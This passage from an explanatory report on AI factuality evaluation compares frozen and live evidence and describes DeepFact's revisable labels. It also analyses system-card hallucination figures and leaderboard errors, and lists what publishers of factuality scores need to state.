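### Frozen corpora, live search and rescoring

A frozen corpus keeps the evidence the same for every model, in effect filling the 2023 column of the invented example. Anyone can add a new model later without rescoring the old ones, provided the verifier is frozen too. Freezing the verifier is difficult if it is a commercial model. For example, Amatya and colleagues couldn't use the judge from the FLAME paper because OpenAI had retired it. An open-weight verifier avoids this problem. The corpus still goes out of date, so the benchmark gradually becomes a weaker measure of how accurate models are on current subjects.

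Scoring all the models by live search on the same day fills the 2026 column. This is the fairest way to tell which model is more accurate now, but nobody can repeat the test later unless the scorer stores the search results. To add a model released a month later, the scorer must either check it against the stored results, which may contain nothing about its claims, or check every model again.

Periodically rescoring stored outputs gives the old model's score on both the old and the new evidence, which is enough to separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the evidence. Each rescoring requires searching for evidence and judging every claim again. It also requires that the outputs were never released where a search could return them as evidence for their own claims. Subjects that change faster need more frequent rescoring.

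For most comparisons, it is probably best to run live search on one day, store the results, and rescore outputs from one or two older models. The older models link each year's results to the previous year's. Suppose the best model of 2025 beats the best of 2024 by 0.04 on 2025 evidence, and the best of 2026 beats the best of 2025 by 0.06 on 2026 evidence. Adding the gains gives 0.10 over two years, but this is approximate because the first gain might differ on 2026 evidence.

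### Labels open to revision

Some benchmarks let people and models challenge the labels. *DeepFact* (2026) does this for sentences from deep research reports, which are long reports that AI agents write after searching many sources. It tests verifiers instead of the models that write the reports. A verifier reads a sentence and the whole report, then decides whether the wider literature supports the sentence, contradicts it or leaves it unsettled.

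To get expert labels, the researchers first recruited doctoral students with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the relevant area. The students checked reports on questions they had written themselves. About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by inserting errors into real sentences, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that was too general.

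Working alone, the experts labelled only 60.8 percent of the hidden tests correctly. In the test set, 120 of the 143 hidden tests contained planted errors, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 84 percent. The experts evidently missed many of the planted errors, but the result doesn't measure their accuracy on ordinary sentences.

The benchmark then went through three rounds of a procedure called Audit-then-Score:

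1. A verifier, called the challenger, labels every sentence.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own label with evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor compares this with the reasoning stored in the benchmark and accepts the change if the challenger has the stronger case.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark.
5. The researchers score the challenger against the new version.

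The experts served as auditors. In the last two rounds, the challenger was DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own verifier. It searches for documents and then runs follow-up queries on each one.

| Round | Challenger | Hidden tests correct (%) | Sentences needing expert work | Share of expert time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8 | 621 | 65.5 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4 | 361 | 21.1 |
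| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 86.0 | 247 | 7.7 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9 | 182 | 5.7 |

The 4.9-point gain at the last step is unlikely to be due to chance. A paired bootstrap gave an interval from 1.4 to 7.9 points. It resampled whole reports because sentences from the same report are not independent. But some of the overall improvement could come from rereading, since the experts went over the same sentences up to four times.

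In the first audit, the experts adopted a correct label from the challenger on 22.4 percent of the hidden tests, and the challenger misled them on 2.8 percent. The expert and the challenger were both wrong on another 11.2 percent, and the audit corrected none of these because errors that no challenger disputes stay in the benchmark.

Revisable labels can also reflect new research. SciFact, an older benchmark with fixed labels, marks as true the claim that ADHD medication doesn't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. DeepFact-Eval rejected it based on newer studies with longer follow-up, one of them from 2024, which found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The newer finding covers a broader range of conditions than the claim, so an auditor still has to decide whether it contradicts the old label.

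On the revised benchmark, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 labelled 83.4 percent of sentences correctly, compared with 69.1 percent for the best competing research agent and 52.5 percent for VeriScore. Based on the published precision and recall, about 60 percent of the sentences were supported, so labelling every sentence as supported would have been more accurate than VeriScore, SAFE and the two similar pipelines tested. These systems rely on search snippets and reject a sentence if any claim in it lacks support, which is a poor fit for dense research writing.

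DeepFact-Eval also had an advantage, because its proposals had shaped the labels in two of the three audits. The researchers acknowledge that repeated updates can adapt a benchmark to a challenger's style of reasoning. They plan a new expert audit whenever updates change more than 5 percent of the labels.

Every result is tied to a version of the benchmark, which has a change log. Scores on different versions aren't directly comparable, but updating an old score takes little work, since a program only has to compare the stored verdicts with the new labels. Producing good labels takes much more work. The benchmark has just 944 sentences but took more than 400 hours of expert time. Auditing a random three quarters of the disputes would have saved some of this time and still reached 89.5 percent on the hidden tests.

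### System cards and leaderboards

Developers usually publish factuality results in system cards, the documents released with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes two procedures. For biographies and LongFact prompts, o3 listed the relevant claims, checked them in batches of ten with a web browser, and marked each one true, false or unsure. For prompts resembling real ChatGPT use, another model with web access looked for errors, and people agreed with it on 75 percent of claims. OpenAI published the grading prompts for the public benchmarks but did not give the dates of the searches.

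The card also reports results for the tested model with and without web access. On biography prompts, o3 made errors in 5.7 percent of its claims when it could browse and 24.2 percent when it couldn't, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and again used prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations. The table combines the August figures from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* with the December figures that the news site Aigazine reported from OpenAI's chart.

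| | GPT-5 Thinking, August | GPT-5 Thinking, December | GPT-5.2 Thinking, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error (%) | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Responses with a major error (%) | 4.8 | 7.3 | 5.8 |

GPT-5.2's share of wrong claims is 3.7 points lower than the figure for GPT-5 in the August card. If Aigazine read the chart correctly, the two models differed by only 0.3 points in the December test. The comparison with August is even more misleading for whole responses, where GPT-5.2 looks 1.0 point worse than GPT-5 but was 1.5 points better when OpenAI tested both in December.

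The evidence is only one possible reason for the shift. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from those at launch. The length of the responses or the counting method probably changed too. GPT-5 Thinking averaged about 7.5 claims per response in August. At that length, an error rate of 1.1 percent would give about 8 wrong claims per hundred responses. Nearly all of them would have to be major errors, each in a different response, for 7.3 percent of responses to contain one.

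OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses different measures again. OpenAI took conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors, then measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. It warns that these rates are much higher than in ordinary use, so they can't continue the earlier series. The selection may also favour the new model if some of the conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model, since those were chosen for that model's reported errors. The card has a dated change log, which records, for example, a correction to its health scores on 22 September. In the section on safety tests, OpenAI says that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, because graders and datasets change.

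Public leaderboards can misreport what a score measures. LLM Stats' *LongFact Objects* puts GPT-5 in first place with a "score of 0.008" out of 1. This appears to be the 0.8 percent error rate from OpenAI's chart, where lower is better. The page also lists SAFE as the benchmark's grader, although OpenAI used o3.

LLMpedia's *Factuality Evaluation*, an audit of text from GPT-5-mini, is more transparent because it identifies its two sources, Wikipedia and selected web pages, and reports separate counts of 17,224 supported, 254 refuted and 15,390 unverifiable verdicts. Readers can therefore see how the counting rule changes the supported share, which is 52 percent of all verdicts but 98.5 percent when unverifiable ones are excluded.

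### What to publish with a score

For others to compare a score with their own, its publisher needs to state:

- **The knowledge source and search method.** Replacing web search with the subject's Wikipedia article lowered precision by about 20 points in the study by Amatya and colleagues.
- **The evidence date.** Scores for the same stored work in EverydayBench fell by 7.6 points in 30 days.
- **The version of the prompts.** New LongFact prompts shifted scores by about 19 points.
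- **The model's settings, including web access.** Browsing cut o3's error rate on biography prompts from 24.2 to 5.7 percent.
- **The extractor.** GPT-4 fell from first to third place when Wanner and colleagues split its biographies by grammar instead of with a prompt.
- **The verifier or judge.** Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.1 in ElementCheck lowered the share of accepted sentences from about 78 to 58 percent.
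- **The value of *K*.** Changing it from 5 to 29 lowered the base model's F1@K on biographies by 0.11.
- **The treatment of empty answers and of irrelevant or unsettled claims.** Leaving out empty answers raised FAITH's precision on general instructions from 0.101 to 0.781.
- **The number of prompts and runs, with a confidence interval.** Two scorings of one model on 64 prompts differed by 1.5 points.
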